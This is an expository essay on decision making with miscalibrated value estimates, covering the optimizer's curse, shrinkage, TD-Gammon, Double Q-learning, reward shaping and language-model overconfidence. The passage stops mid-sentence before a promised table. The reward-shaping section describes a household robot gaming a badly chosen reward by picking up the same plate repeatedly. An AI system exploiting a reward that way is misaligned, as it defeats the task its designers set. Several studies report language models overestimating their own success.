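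If forecasts are not decision calibrated, the best cautious policy depends on what the chooser knows about the forecasts' errors. In one common case, forecasts are right on average within each of several bins, and Kiyani and colleagues advise acting on the bin's average instead of the exact forecast. Suppose a model's forecasts of a treatment's success between 0.5 and 0.6 average 0.54, and the alternative treatment is known to work 56% of the time. A patient with a forecast of 0.58 should get the alternative, because the calibration check supports only 0.54. This advice differs from trusting the exact forecast only if the bin contains forecasts on both sides of 0.56.

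A model with a linear final layer needs no recalibration to make its errors uncorrelated with its forecasts if it has been fully trained to minimise squared error. Kiyani and colleagues derived a cautious rule from this property and tested it on forecasts of bicycle rentals and Californian house prices, each with three possible actions. They measured the average utility on ordinary test data and on data with altered outcomes. They altered the outcomes to do as much harm as possible to someone who trusts the forecasts, while keeping the errors uncorrelated with the forecasts.

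| Dataset | Test outcomes | Trusting the forecasts | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | Ordinary | 0.474 | 0.463 |
| Bicycle rentals | Altered | 0.393 | 0.412 |
| House prices | Ordinary | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| House prices | Altered | 0.155 | 0.166 |

The cautious rule lowered utility by 2% to 4% on ordinary data and raised it by 5% to 7% on the altered data. The experiment altered the outcomes to be as bad as possible, so it doesn't show how often the cautious rule would help in practice. The theory also assumes a finite number of actions and a decision maker who cares only about average results, not how much they vary.

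### The optimizer's curse

Many value estimates are unbiased but not calibrated. A company might test several product designs, each on a random sample of customers, and use each design's average result as the estimate of its value. The errors for each design average to zero over repeated tests, but the design with the highest estimate will probably do worse than estimated, because a design is more likely to come first when its estimate is too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named and analysed this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

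Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate and takes that estimate at face value will overestimate the option's value by 0.85 on average. The highest estimate is too high seven times out of eight, because it is below zero only if all three errors are negative, while the estimate for an option picked in advance is too high half of the time.

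The overestimate shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart. Smith and Winkler calculated it for different separations between the true values, but an error in their simulation made most of the published figures too low. At a separation of 1.0, the original paper gave an overestimate of 0.22 instead of the correct 0.54. Their *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (2007) gives the corrected numbers, some of which appear below.

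| Separation between true values | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 98% |

In general, the highest of several unbiased estimates is, on average, at least as large as the true value of the option it selects. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the highest estimate is at least as large as the highest of the average estimates. When the estimates are unbiased, the highest average estimate is the true value of the best option, and the chosen option can't be worth more than that. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) uses the same inequality to explain why a decision that looks best on the available data tends to do worse on new data, and relates the effect to overfitting in machine learning.

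The curse is consistent with the theorem that the highest of several jointly calibrated estimates is right on average, because the estimates here are unbiased but not calibrated. An option is worth zero whether its estimate is 0.85 or −0.85. Jointly calibrated estimates would be zero for all three options, so the highest would be correct.

### Disappointment is not the same as a bad choice

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the same Columbia University blog that carried Hullman's argument, stresses that the curse makes the estimate too high but doesn't necessarily make the choice worse. When three options are equally good, any choice has zero regret, even though the chosen option's estimate is 0.85 too high. The post also considers a series of separate decisions, each between two options. Someone who picks the option with the higher estimate each time and averages those estimates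 will overestimate the value of the whole series. The errors don't cancel out, because every choice favours an estimate that is too high.

*Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes three quantities that researchers have used to measure the size of the problem. Suppose option X is worth 0.62 but estimated at 0.59, and option Y is worth 0.58 but estimated at 0.66. The chooser takes Y. The disappointment is 0.08, the amount by which Y's estimate exceeds its true value. Y's estimate also exceeds the value of X, the best option, by 0.04. The regret is the value lost by not choosing X, which is also 0.04. Disappointment always equals the sum of the other two, so a large disappointment doesn't by itself show that the choice was wrong.

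### Unequal noise can change the order

If all the estimates are equally noisy, correcting them for the optimizer's curse usually lowers the high ones without changing their order. But if some are noisier than others, the correction can change which option looks best.

The correction starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how true values vary among options of this kind before anyone has tested them. Suppose true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and each estimate adds independent noise. If everything is normally distributed, the average true value of the options with a given estimate is

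estimate × prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance).

The fraction is the share of the variation in the estimates that comes from real differences between options. The rest is noise, so the formula shrinks each estimate towards the prior mean of 0.

| Option | Raw estimate | Noise variance | Fraction kept | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly tested | 2.0 | 3 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
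| Well tested | 1.0 | 0.25 | 4/5 | 0.8 |

The poorly tested option has twice the raw estimate, but the well-tested one is better on average. Under these assumptions, however, the well-tested option is better only about 62% of the time.

Shrinking turns unbiased estimates into calibrated ones. If the prior is right and the options are independent of each other, the shrunken estimates are jointly calibrated, so the theorem applies. Picking the highest shrunken estimate is then the best rule for anyone who knows the raw estimates and how noisy they are. If the options tend to be good or bad together, as A and B do in the always-wrong example, each option's estimate also carries information about the others. Smith and Winkler allow for this by using a joint prior over the true values.

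### What if the prior is wrong?

This solution, which the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* calls "rather straightforward", uses simple arithmetic, but its answer depends on a prior that may be wrong. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) note in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that Bayesian analysis is sensitive to the choice of prior, and arguably more so when people select options by their results.

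In the example, the order reverses only if the prior variance is below 2.5. If true values have a variance of 4, the shrunken estimates are about 1.14 for the poorly tested option and 0.94 for the well-tested one, so the original order was right. With a prior variance of 1, a prior mean above about 0.55 would also restore the original order. The original order would also return if the noise variance of the well-tested option were really 2 instead of 0.25, because its shrunken estimate would then be only 0.33.

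A wrong prior can also leave part of the overestimate in place. When three options are all worth zero, a prior variance of 1 is too large because the true values don't vary. Shrinking the estimates by half then reduces the average overestimate from 0.85 to about 0.42. A prior that is too narrow makes good options look worse than they are.

These are good reasons to test several priors, but they don't justify using the raw estimates. As the prior variance grows, the fraction kept approaches 1, so ranking options by their raw estimates amounts to assuming that true values vary enormously. A company whose past products have all had similar sales has no reason to assume this. The choice of prior also matters less when the estimates are equally noisy and share a prior, because shrinking them then doesn't change their order.

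People who make many similar decisions can estimate the prior from past results. If the estimates from a large set of experiments have a variance of 3 and noise accounts for 2 of it, the true effects have a variance of about 1. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in a later paper with the same title, use this kind of approach for online experiments at Meta, where teams launch the product changes that did best in tests. Their method also adjusts the amount of shrinkage for each experiment, to limit the damage from a wrong prior. They report less bias and more accurate uncertainty ranges than existing methods in simulations and on Meta's own data, even when the assumptions were substantially wrong. However, Meta was evaluating its own method. Someone making a new kind of decision would also have no past results from which to estimate the prior.

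Simeone describes an approach that needs no prior. The agent considers every outcome distribution consistent with the data at a chosen level of confidence, and picks the action with the best worst case. If the true distribution is in this set 95% of the time, the chosen action will be worth less than its worst-case figure at most 5% of the time. A simple version for the two options compares their lower confidence limits, which are −1.39 for the poorly tested option and 0.02 for the well-tested one. Both limits hold at least 95% of the time. This method also favours the well-tested option, but would do so even if true values had a variance of 4 and the poorly tested option were better on average.

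## How can a miscalibrated estimate rank the options well?

A value estimate can be much too high or too low and still rank the options correctly, as long as its errors affect all the actions alike. Scales that add two kilograms to every weight still show which of two suitcases is heavier. The size of the errors matters less to the choice than how much they differ between actions.

### Distortions that leave the choice unchanged

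Adding the same number to every estimate in a decision, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change their order. More generally, neither does applying the same strictly increasing function to every action's estimate. A strictly increasing function always gives a larger output for a larger input. The table shows distorted versions of the true values from the earlier decision between X, Y and Z.

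| Distortion | X | Y | Z | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.30 | X |
| Add 0.30 to each | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.60 | X |
| Halve each | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.15 | X |
| Square each | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.09 | X |
| Add 0.05 to Y only | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.30 | Y |

The distortion can vary between decisions. Suppose one decision offers actions worth 0.8 and 0.7, with estimates of 0.3 and 0.2, and another offers actions worth 0.3 and 0.2, with estimates of 0.8 and 0.7. Someone who picks the highest estimate takes the best action both times, although every estimate is wrong by 0.5. A test that pooled the four actions would find only two of the six pairs in the right order, because the estimates misorder every pair that spans the two decisions. An estimator can therefore fail a pooled test even if it ranks the actions within each decision perfectly. It can also pass a pooled test without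 being able to rank the actions within a decision at all.

Some systems choose actions at random, giving higher probabilities to those with higher estimates. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, calls a policy "advantage-based" if these probabilities depend only on the differences between the estimates. Adding the same constant to every estimate doesn't change such a policy, but rescaling the estimates can. Under the common softmax rule, an action's probability is proportional to exp(β × estimate), where β sets how strongly the rule favours high estimates. If β is 10 and only X and Y are available, the rule picks X 60% of the time. Doubling both estimates raises this to 69%, even though their order stays the same.

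An increasing function is sure to preserve the ranking of the options only if it is applied after averaging over the possible outcomes. Suppose a company can launch a product that will earn either nothing or £1 million, with equal probability, or one that will certainly earn £0.4 million. The risky product earns more on average, £0.5 million against £0.4 million. But if the company scores each outcome by the square root of its profit in millions, the risky product averages 0.5 and the safe one gets 0.63, so the safe one ranks first even though the square root keeps the outcomes in order.

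Systems that learn what people want by asking them to compare outcomes face this problem. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that error-free comparisons reveal only the order of outcomes, which isn't enough to find the best policy when actions have uncertain results. Comparisons with errors can be more informative. If people make more mistakes when two outcomes are close in value, the frequency of mistakes reveals how far apart the outcomes are. This works only if people's mistakes closely follow the assumed pattern.

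### Recalibrating each type of action separately

A distortion that differs between types of action can change their ranking. Suppose a hospital's estimates of a patient's chance of recovery are exact for medication but 0.10 too high for surgery. If the true chances are 0.65 with medication and 0.60 with surgery, the estimates are 0.65 and 0.70, and surgery is wrongly ranked first.

Recalibrating all the estimates with one strictly increasing function leaves their ranking unchanged, whether it was right or wrong, because 0.70 will always map to a higher number than 0.65. A correction that is not strictly increasing may create ties, for instance by replacing all estimates between 0.5 and 0.7 with their average.

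Subtracting 0.10 from the estimates for surgery alone would put the two treatments in the right order. But correcting each treatment separately can also break an order that was right. In the next example, half of the patients have mild cases and half have severe ones, and surgery is always better by 0.1.

| | True value: surgery, medication | Original estimates | Estimates after separate recalibration |
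|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.5 |
| Severe cases | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.1 |

The original estimates correctly rank surgery above medication for every patient. Recalibration lowers the estimate for surgery, which is the same for all patients, from 0.5 to the average true value of 0.4. It also raises the estimate for medication in mild cases from 0.4 to 0.5. The estimates for both treatments are now marginally calibrated, but the hospital gives medication to patients with mild cases, and the average recovery rate falls from 40% to 35%.

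In mild cases, both original estimates were 0.1 too low, so the errors cancelled when the two were compared. Separate recalibration removed the error for medication but doubled the error for surgery. Joint recalibration would have given the true values, because the two kinds of case have different lists of estimates. Anyone who recalibrates each type separately without checking the full lists should retest the ranking afterwards.

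### How similar the errors need to be

Suppose action a is better than action b by a gap g, and let e(a) and e(b) be the errors of their estimates, each equal to the estimate minus the true value. Then

v(a) − v(b) = g + e(a) − e(b).

The estimate ranks the better action, a, above the worse action, b, if e(b) − e(a) is less than the gap g. The order is therefore always right if the two errors differ by less than the gap, however large each error is. If they differ by more than the gap, the order is reversed only if e(b) is greater than e(a).

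When errors vary from decision to decision, their correlation ρ measures how closely they move together. If both errors have a standard deviation of σ, the variance of their difference is σ² + σ² − 2ρσ², so its standard deviation is

σ√(2(1 − ρ)).

If the errors are also normally distributed and have mean zero, the probability of the right order is the probability that a standard normal variable is below g divided by this number. The table uses σ = 0.1 and a gap of 0.02, so a typical error is five times the gap.

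| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.141 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 58% |
| 0.9 | 0.045 | 67% |
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 92% |
| 0.999 | 0.004 | over 99.99% |

A moderate correlation between the errors hardly helps, since at 0.5 the order is right only 58% of the time. But a correlation of 0.99 helps as much as reducing the standard deviation of independent errors from 0.1 to 0.01.

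A correlation this high is plausible because the actions in a decision share the same V(s). Any error in estimating how favourable the situation is shifts all their estimates equally and cancels when they are compared, leaving only the errors in their advantages. An error of about 0.1 in V(s), plus a separate error of 0.01 in each advantage, gives the correlation of 0.99 in the table.

The best action is harder to identify when there are many options. If the best of twenty actions is 0.02 better than each of the others, it gets the highest estimate about 56% of the time at ρ = 0.99 and 7% of the time at ρ = 0. A wrong choice loses only 0.02 of value in either case.

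A high correlation between the errors doesn't help if they differ on average. If the average error (estimate minus true value) is 0.03 higher for the worse action than for the better one, the order is right only 24% of the time at ρ = 0.99. At ρ = 0 it is right 47% of the time, because the difference between the random errors varies more and so outweighs the bias more often.

The errors must also be similar in size. If their standard deviations are 0.10 and 0.05, the chance of ranking the options correctly at ρ = 0.99 drops from 92% to 65%. Even perfectly correlated errors wouldn't cancel in that case, because one is always twice as large as the other.

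### TD-Gammon's large errors and strong play

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself and played at master level despite inaccurate value estimates. On each roll of the dice, it estimated the expected number of points after each legal move and chose the move with the highest estimate.

The estimates were commonly wrong by a tenth of a point or more, and master-level play often depends on much smaller differences. Yet version 2.1 of the program lost a 40-game session against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by only one point. He judged it within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best human players.

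Tesauro attributes this to the similarity of the positions being compared. The candidates all result from small changes to the same starting position, and a neural network tends to treat similar inputs alike. Its estimates are therefore wrong by roughly the same amount for every candidate, and the errors cancel in the comparison.

Tesauro doesn't give a figure for the correlation between the errors in the network's estimates for different moves, but results for an earlier version of the network indicate how high it would have to be. *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* reports that the earlier version's predictions were accurate only to about 10%, while the best move usually differed from the others by 1% or less. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the gap between two moves is 0.01, the correlation must be 0.9975 for the network to order the moves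 correctly 92% of the time. With a correlation of 0.99, it would order them correctly 76% of the time.

Strong play is only indirect evidence for this explanation, because a program can win without always choosing the best move. Thousands of rollouts of each candidate position give more direct evidence. For about 30 years, experts favoured one way of playing certain opening rolls. TD-Gammon's rollouts then showed that an alternative was better, and it did well in tournaments and became the near-universal choice. The tournament results are a useful independent test because the rollouts used TD-Gammon to check its own preference. Experts also trusted weaker programs' rollouts for comparing moves, though less for deciding whether to double the stakes.

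A network can also learn to compare moves without estimating their absolute values. In *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*, Tesauro and Sejnowski trained a network on a human expert's relative scores for moves, which ranged from −100 for the worst possible move to +100 for the best. They expected this to make the network more sensitive to differences between close alternatives.

But networks that later learned absolute chances of winning from their own games did better. The best of them won 66.2% of its games against a standard commercial program, compared with 59.4% for the best network trained on expert preferences. This shows that training on absolute values doesn't have to lead to poor rankings. It isn't evidence that absolute values are a better training target, because the networks also learned from different data.

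### Why errors may stop cancelling

Errors cancel less well when the actions lead to very different situations. TD-Gammon compared positions that differed by a move or two, but a company might have to choose between a price cut and a merger. There is little reason to expect an estimator to be wrong by the same amount about both.

Similar situations can have very different values. Tesauro notes that the dice make backgammon unusually smooth, so small changes to a position produce small changes in the chance of winning. In chess, by contrast, the position of one pawn can decide whether a game is won or drawn. If a network gives nearly the same estimate to a won position and a drawn one that differ only in that pawn, its errors on them are very different.

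An estimator's inputs may also describe the situation in a way that favours one type of action. An early version of Tesauro and Sejnowski's network tended to pile too many pieces onto certain points of the board. Tesauro and Sejnowski traced this to an input that switched on both when a move secured a new point and when it changed the number of pieces on a point already secured. Securing a point is often valuable, so the network learned to give this input a large positive weight, and moves that merely added pieces got the same bonus. The problem disappeared after they gave the two cases separate inputs.

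Separate data for each action can have a similar effect. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, show this with ten actions that have the same true value in any given state. They fit a separate curve for each action to exact values at a sample of states, and each sample leaves out different states. The data contain no noise, but the ten curves still differ, and the highest is above the true value in almost every state.

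### Uniform and uneven overestimation

That demonstration is part of a study of Q-learning, a standard method of learning action values. After each step, Q-learning moves the estimate for the action taken towards a target:

reward + γ × the highest estimate in the next state.

The target tends to be too high because of the optimizer's curse. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that overestimating all values uniformly would probably do no harm, since the relative preferences between actions would stay the same. They argue that in practice the errors differ between states and actions.

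Overestimation can distort the ranking of actions when they lead to states with different numbers of actions. Van Hasselt and colleagues show that if a state has m equally good actions, and the errors in their estimates are independent and spread evenly between −ε and ε, the highest estimate is too high by ε(m − 1)/(m + 1) on average. With ε = 0.1, this is 0.033 for two actions and 0.090 for twenty. Without discounting (γ = 1), an action that leads to the state with twenty actions will therefore look about 0.06 better on average than an equally good action that leads to the state with two. Later updates can carry this error back to earlier decisions.

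Van Hasselt and colleagues studied DQN, a neural network trained by Q-learning to play Atari video games. They compared its estimates with the rewards its best policies earned and found that it overestimated them in all 49 games. In Pong, DQN slightly overestimated its results but still played optimally. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores fell as its estimates rose.

They then tested Double DQN, which uses one network to select the best next action and an older copy of that network to estimate its value. If the first network overrates an action, the copy is less likely to overrate it too. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) calls this only a partial remedy for the bias.

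The median score across the 49 games rose from 93.5% with DQN to 114.7% with Double DQN, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%. Because the two methods differed only in their targets, the improvement is good evidence that overestimation had been harming play. But the effect varied by game. Double DQN raised the score on Asterix from 70% to 180%, but it scored lower than DQN in 18 games, including Centipede, where the score fell from 63% to 21%.

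### Reward shaping

Some reinforcement learning methods change the values that a system learns without changing which actions are best. In reward shaping, a designer adds extra rewards for progress so that the system can start learning before it reaches the end of a task. Badly chosen rewards can lead it away from the task. Suppose a household robot gets 1 for putting away a clean plate within 40 steps, and an extra 0.1 each time it picks up a plate. It can get 2 by picking up and putting down the same plate 20 times.

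Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward whenever the system moves from s to a new state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Picking up the plate might now add 0.1 to the reward, but putting it down again would subtract 0.1 if γ = 1, so repeating the two actions gains nothing.

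To see why the best actions stay the same, add up the shaping rewards along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each by γ for every step of delay:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Each potential after Φ(s₀) is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the potential is zero when the task ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends on the current state but not on the action, so shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount.

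Suppose the robot is holding a dirty plate, a state with a potential of 0.2. Its true chance of success is 0.8 if it washes the plate and 0 if it puts the plate away dirty. Shaping subtracts the potential from both, giving values of 0.6 and −0.2. A negative number can't be a probability of success, so these values are badly miscalibrated for the original task, but the gap between the two actions is still 0.8.

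Wiewiora proves that Q-learning with shaping rewards makes the same updates as Q-learning without them if the learner without them starts with estimates that are higher by the potential Φ(s). The two learners also behave identically under any advantage-based policy. The potential can still affect how fast they learn, because a learner can take exponentially longer to find a goal if its starting estimates are too low.

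Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. In a known environment, many more changes are safe. Skalse and colleagues describe every reward change that preserves the full set of optimal policies. The best actions in each state must stay best, but the order of the others can change. The requirements are stricter for a softmax policy because it also depends on how much better one action is than another.

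### Is order easier to learn than value?

Engineers often compare designs for factories or communication networks by running noisy simulations. One approach, ordinal optimization, aims to find a good design without measuring precisely how good it is. *Ordinal Optimization* (2013), in the Encyclopedia of Operations Research and Management Science, explains that the order of the designs becomes reliable exponentially fast as the number of simulations grows, while the estimates improve more slowly.

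Suppose each simulation of a design gives the design's true value plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. An engineer simulates two designs the same number of times and compares their average results.

| Runs per design | Typical error of each average | Chance of the wrong order, gap 0.2 | Chance of the wrong order, gap 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 8% | 44% |
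| 400 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 39% |
| 900 | 0.03 | 0.001% | 34% |

With a gap of 0.2, going from 100 to 400 runs halves the typical error but cuts the chance of getting the order wrong by a factor of more than 30. With a gap of 0.02, the same increase barely reduces that chance, and the engineer would need 10,000 runs per design to bring it down to 8%. Order is therefore easier to learn than value only if the gap is large enough compared with the noise. When the gap is small, though, choosing the worse design loses little value.

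Engineers can compare two designs more easily by running both with the same random inputs, such as the same sequence of customer arrivals. If the two results then have a correlation of 0.9, the comparison needs only a tenth as many runs to be equally reliable. *Optimal Computing Budget Allocation Under Correlated Sampling* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2004) works out the best way to divide a fixed number of runs between two designs whose results are correlated.

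More simulations reduce random noise but not systematic error. If the simulator overrates the worse design by 0.3 and the true gap is 0.2, that design will appear better by 0.1 on average. The engineer will get the wrong order 76% of the time with 100 runs per design and 98% with 900. A trained value model has the same problem if it consistently overrates one type of action. More data of the same kind will make it more likely to produce the wrong order.

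## When is the right order not enough?

An error that raises the estimates for two designs equally doesn't affect the choice between them. It matters if a company can also build neither, because the estimate for building nothing doesn't contain the same error. The order of the designs can't show whether the better one is worth building.

### Thresholds and outside options

An outside option is an alternative that the estimator doesn't score, such as doing nothing. Suppose a company ranks three plans using estimates that are all £3 million too high.

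| Option | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | −£1 million | £2 million |
| Plan B | −£2 million | £1 million |
| Plan C | −£4 million | −£1 million |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 (known) |

The estimates rank the plans correctly, but the company launches plan A and loses £1 million it could have kept. The same problem affects any rule that compares an estimate with a fixed number, such as going ahead only if the chance of success is above 80%.

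Many of the reward models that score chatbots' answers have no fixed zero point. They learn from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, point out that adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt would fit these choices equally well. A system that writes several answers and returns the one with the highest score may therefore return the least bad of a poor set. They address this by letting people reject all the answers and fixing the score for rejection at zero. An answer then has a positive score if people are more likely to choose it than to reject everything.

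A zero point doesn't protect against the optimizer's curse. Rho and Lee tested their method on 1,000 film-review prompts, with a sentiment classifier in place of human judges. When a small language model wrote one answer per prompt, the reward model gave positive scores to 104 bad answers. When it wrote 32 and kept the best, the number rose to 210, although average quality improved. Rho and Lee then had it write up to two batches of 16, stopping after the first if an answer scored above 0.60. If it wrote a second batch, the best answer needed a score of 0.75 to be accepted. This reduced accepted bad answers to 63, with only a small loss of average quality.

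### Deciding whether to attempt a task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested how language models choose when they can decline a task. They offered each model a series of nine coding contracts, each of which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The model had a 50% chance of being able to complete each one, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, the same as declining them all. A model that knew which tasks it could do could accept only those and average $0.50 per contract offered.

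Most models did better than chance at telling which tasks they could do, but all of them overestimated how likely they were to succeed. Their decisions were roughly rational given those estimates, so they accepted too many contracts. GPT-4.1 remained overconfident, and its average profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and came to accept only about half of the contracts. This stricter threshold raised its profits, even though it got no better at telling which tasks it could do.

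Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and the contract experiment didn't let them reason before they decided. Newer models are also overconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on computer-terminal tasks before they started. Average predictions exceeded actual success rates by 13 percentage points (GLM-5.2) to 41 points (the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B).

### Doubling the stake in backgammon

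Backgammon players can choose a move by ranking the possible positions, but they need to know their actual chance of winning to make decisions about the stake. Either player can offer to double the stake. The opponent must then either give up and lose the current stake, or accept and gain the sole right to offer the next double.

Suppose the stake is 1 point, and ignore later doubles and the wins that count double or triple. An opponent who accepts with a chance p of winning gets

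2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2

points on average, while one who declines gets −1. Accepting is therefore right if p is above 0.25. If the true chance is 0.22 but the estimate is 0.27, the opponent accepts and loses 1.12 points on average instead of 1. An error of this size is realistic. At the original stake it amounts to a tenth of a point, and TD-Gammon's estimates were commonly wrong by at least that much.

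Tesauro added a separate algorithm to handle doubling instead of training TD-Gammon to do it. The algorithm put TD-Gammon's estimates into a formula from the 1970s, so any error in their size could affect the decision. Minor doubling errors were among the few weaknesses Robertie saw in the program's play.

Shared errors may also explain why experts trusted weaker programs' rollouts less for doubling than for comparing moves. A program that misplays a certain type of position probably shifts the results for all candidate moves in the same direction. The moves can still be ranked correctly, but the estimated chance of winning will be wrong.

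### Choosing a threshold when the estimates may be wrong

Sometimes a decision maker doesn't know how wrong the estimates are but can put a limit on the error. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, work out the best threshold for this case. They consider a doctor who treats patients whose predicted risk of an illness is above a threshold t. If the predictions are calibrated, the best threshold depends only on the costs:

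(1 − t)/t = benefit of treating someone who needs it / harm of treating someone who doesn't.

A threshold of 0.05 means the benefit is 19 times the harm. If the harm is 1, treating patients with a true risk of q gains an average of 19q − (1 − q) = 20(q − 0.05) per patient.

Now suppose that each predicted risk may be up to 0.07 too high or too low. Patients with a prediction of 0.04 then have a true risk between 0 and 0.11. If it is 0, treating them loses 20 × 0.05 = 1. If it is 0.11, not treating them loses 20 × 0.06 = 1.2. Treatment has the smaller worst-case regret, although the prediction is below the usual threshold. The two worst cases are equal at a prediction of 0.03, which becomes the new threshold.

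The same comparison gives the threshold for any maximum error α up to 0.5.

| Usual threshold t | Threshold with the smallest worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| Below α/2 | 0 |
| α/2 to α | 2t − α |
| α to 1 − α | t |
| 1 − α to 1 − α/2 | 2t − (1 − α) |
| Above 1 − α/2 | 1 |

In the middle range, a prediction at the threshold could be too high or too low by the same amount, so there is no reason to move the threshold. Near 0, a prediction can't be too high by more than its own value, so underestimates are the greater danger and the threshold falls. Near 1, overestimates are the greater danger and the threshold rises.

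If α bounds only the average error, some predictions may be off by much more than α, and the threshold moves more. With an average error of up to 0.07, the threshold of 0.05 would drop to the lowest risk the model can predict, and the doctor would treat almost everyone.

Rothblum and Yona tested their thresholds on predictions of death within six months for 2,159 patients with brain injuries. The model's inputs didn't include whether a patient had suffered a lack of oxygen, and its predictions for patients who had were poorly calibrated. With the usual threshold, using the model for these patients was sometimes worse than treating all of them or none. The threshold for average errors, with α set to 0.2, effectively removed this harm. But assuming a large error greatly reduced the benefit when the model had plenty of training data. The threshold for maximum errors often did worse than the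 usual one even with the correct α, because a few rarely used predictions had large errors.

The method also ignores the direction of the error. For the $1 contracts, the usual threshold is a 50% chance of success, and the method keeps that threshold for any error limit up to 0.5, even though every model was overconfident. Someone who knows that a model's estimates are 0.2 too high should accept a contract only if the estimate is above 0.7. Learning the direction and size of the error requires known outcomes, and the ICLR Blogposts article on calibrated probabilities likewise concludes that a threshold for an untrusted model has to come from cases with known results.

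### Gambles

Knowing that A is better than B and B is better than C isn't enough to choose between B and an even chance of A or C. If A is worth 1 and C is worth 0, the gamble is worth 0.5. B is better than the gamble if it is worth 0.6 and worse if it is worth 0.4, but the order of A, B and C is the same in both cases. A patient faces this kind of choice if one treatment reliably brings a partial recovery and another brings either a full recovery or none.

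Some errors in the size of the estimates don't change the choice here. If B is worth 0.6, adding 0.3 to all three values gives 0.9 for B and 0.8 for the gamble, and halving them gives 0.3 and 0.25, so B still wins. But other distortions that keep the values in the same order can reverse the choice, as the square root did for the risky and safe products. Estimates rank every gamble correctly only if they differ from the true values by no more than a shared constant and a shared positive multiplier.

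This can also affect which move a backgammon program chooses. A program that looks ahead to the opponent's turn has to average its estimates over the 21 possible combinations of the dice, and that average depends on the sizes of the estimates as well as their order.

### Comparing gains from different decisions

Someone who can't make every improvement at once has to compare gains from different decisions. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare two language models. The first corrects a dangerous medical error in its answer to one prompt, a gain of 100. The second improves the style of its answers to two other prompts, a gain of 0.2 each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but the first is far better overall. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method using only comparisons between answers to the same prompt can always find the best model.

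Comparisons can fail to show how large an improvement is, because people don't always disagree more about small improvements than about large ones. Whitfill and Slocum point out that almost everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and almost everyone would prefer correct medical advice, so comparisons would make the two improvements look equally important. They asked five people how much they would pay for each of more than 25,000 improvements. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on comparisons. The test favours the first model because it was trained on the same kind of data it had to predict, but the result suggests that the amounts contain information that the comparisons lack.

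Combining estimates from different sources can also produce a wrong ranking. Suppose one department forecasts its projects' chances of success accurately, and another's forecasts are all 0.2 too high. Each department ranks its own projects correctly, but a project from the second department with a 0.5 chance of success will be forecast at 0.7 and rank above a project from the first with a 0.6 chance.

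### Dividing a budget

Suppose a language model will attempt each of three maths problems once and has time for one extra attempt. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, a second attempt raises the chance of solving it by p(1 − p).

| Chances of success | Gain from a second attempt | Best use of the extra attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.3, 0.02 | 0.09, 0.21, 0.02 | Second problem |
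| 0.6, 0.3, 0.02 | 0.24, 0.21, 0.02 | First problem |

The problems are in the same order of difficulty in both rows, but the best use of the extra attempt differs. *Learning How Hard to Think* (2024) allocates a budget according to this kind of predicted gain and notes that some problems should perhaps get no attempts because the model never solves them.

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, instead aim for a fixed chance C of getting at least one correct answer. This takes about

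log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

attempts. For a 99% chance, a problem with p = 0.5 needs 7 attempts and one with p = 0.1 needs 44. If the estimate for the harder problem is 0.5, it gets only 7 attempts, and the chance that any of them is correct is 52%.

Park and colleagues estimated p with a process reward model, which scores partial solutions. The experiment below used the original reward model throughout to pick the best answer, and varied only the method of setting the number of attempts. The table shows accuracy on 500 maths problems for two language models, with the share of the maximum 64 attempts in brackets.

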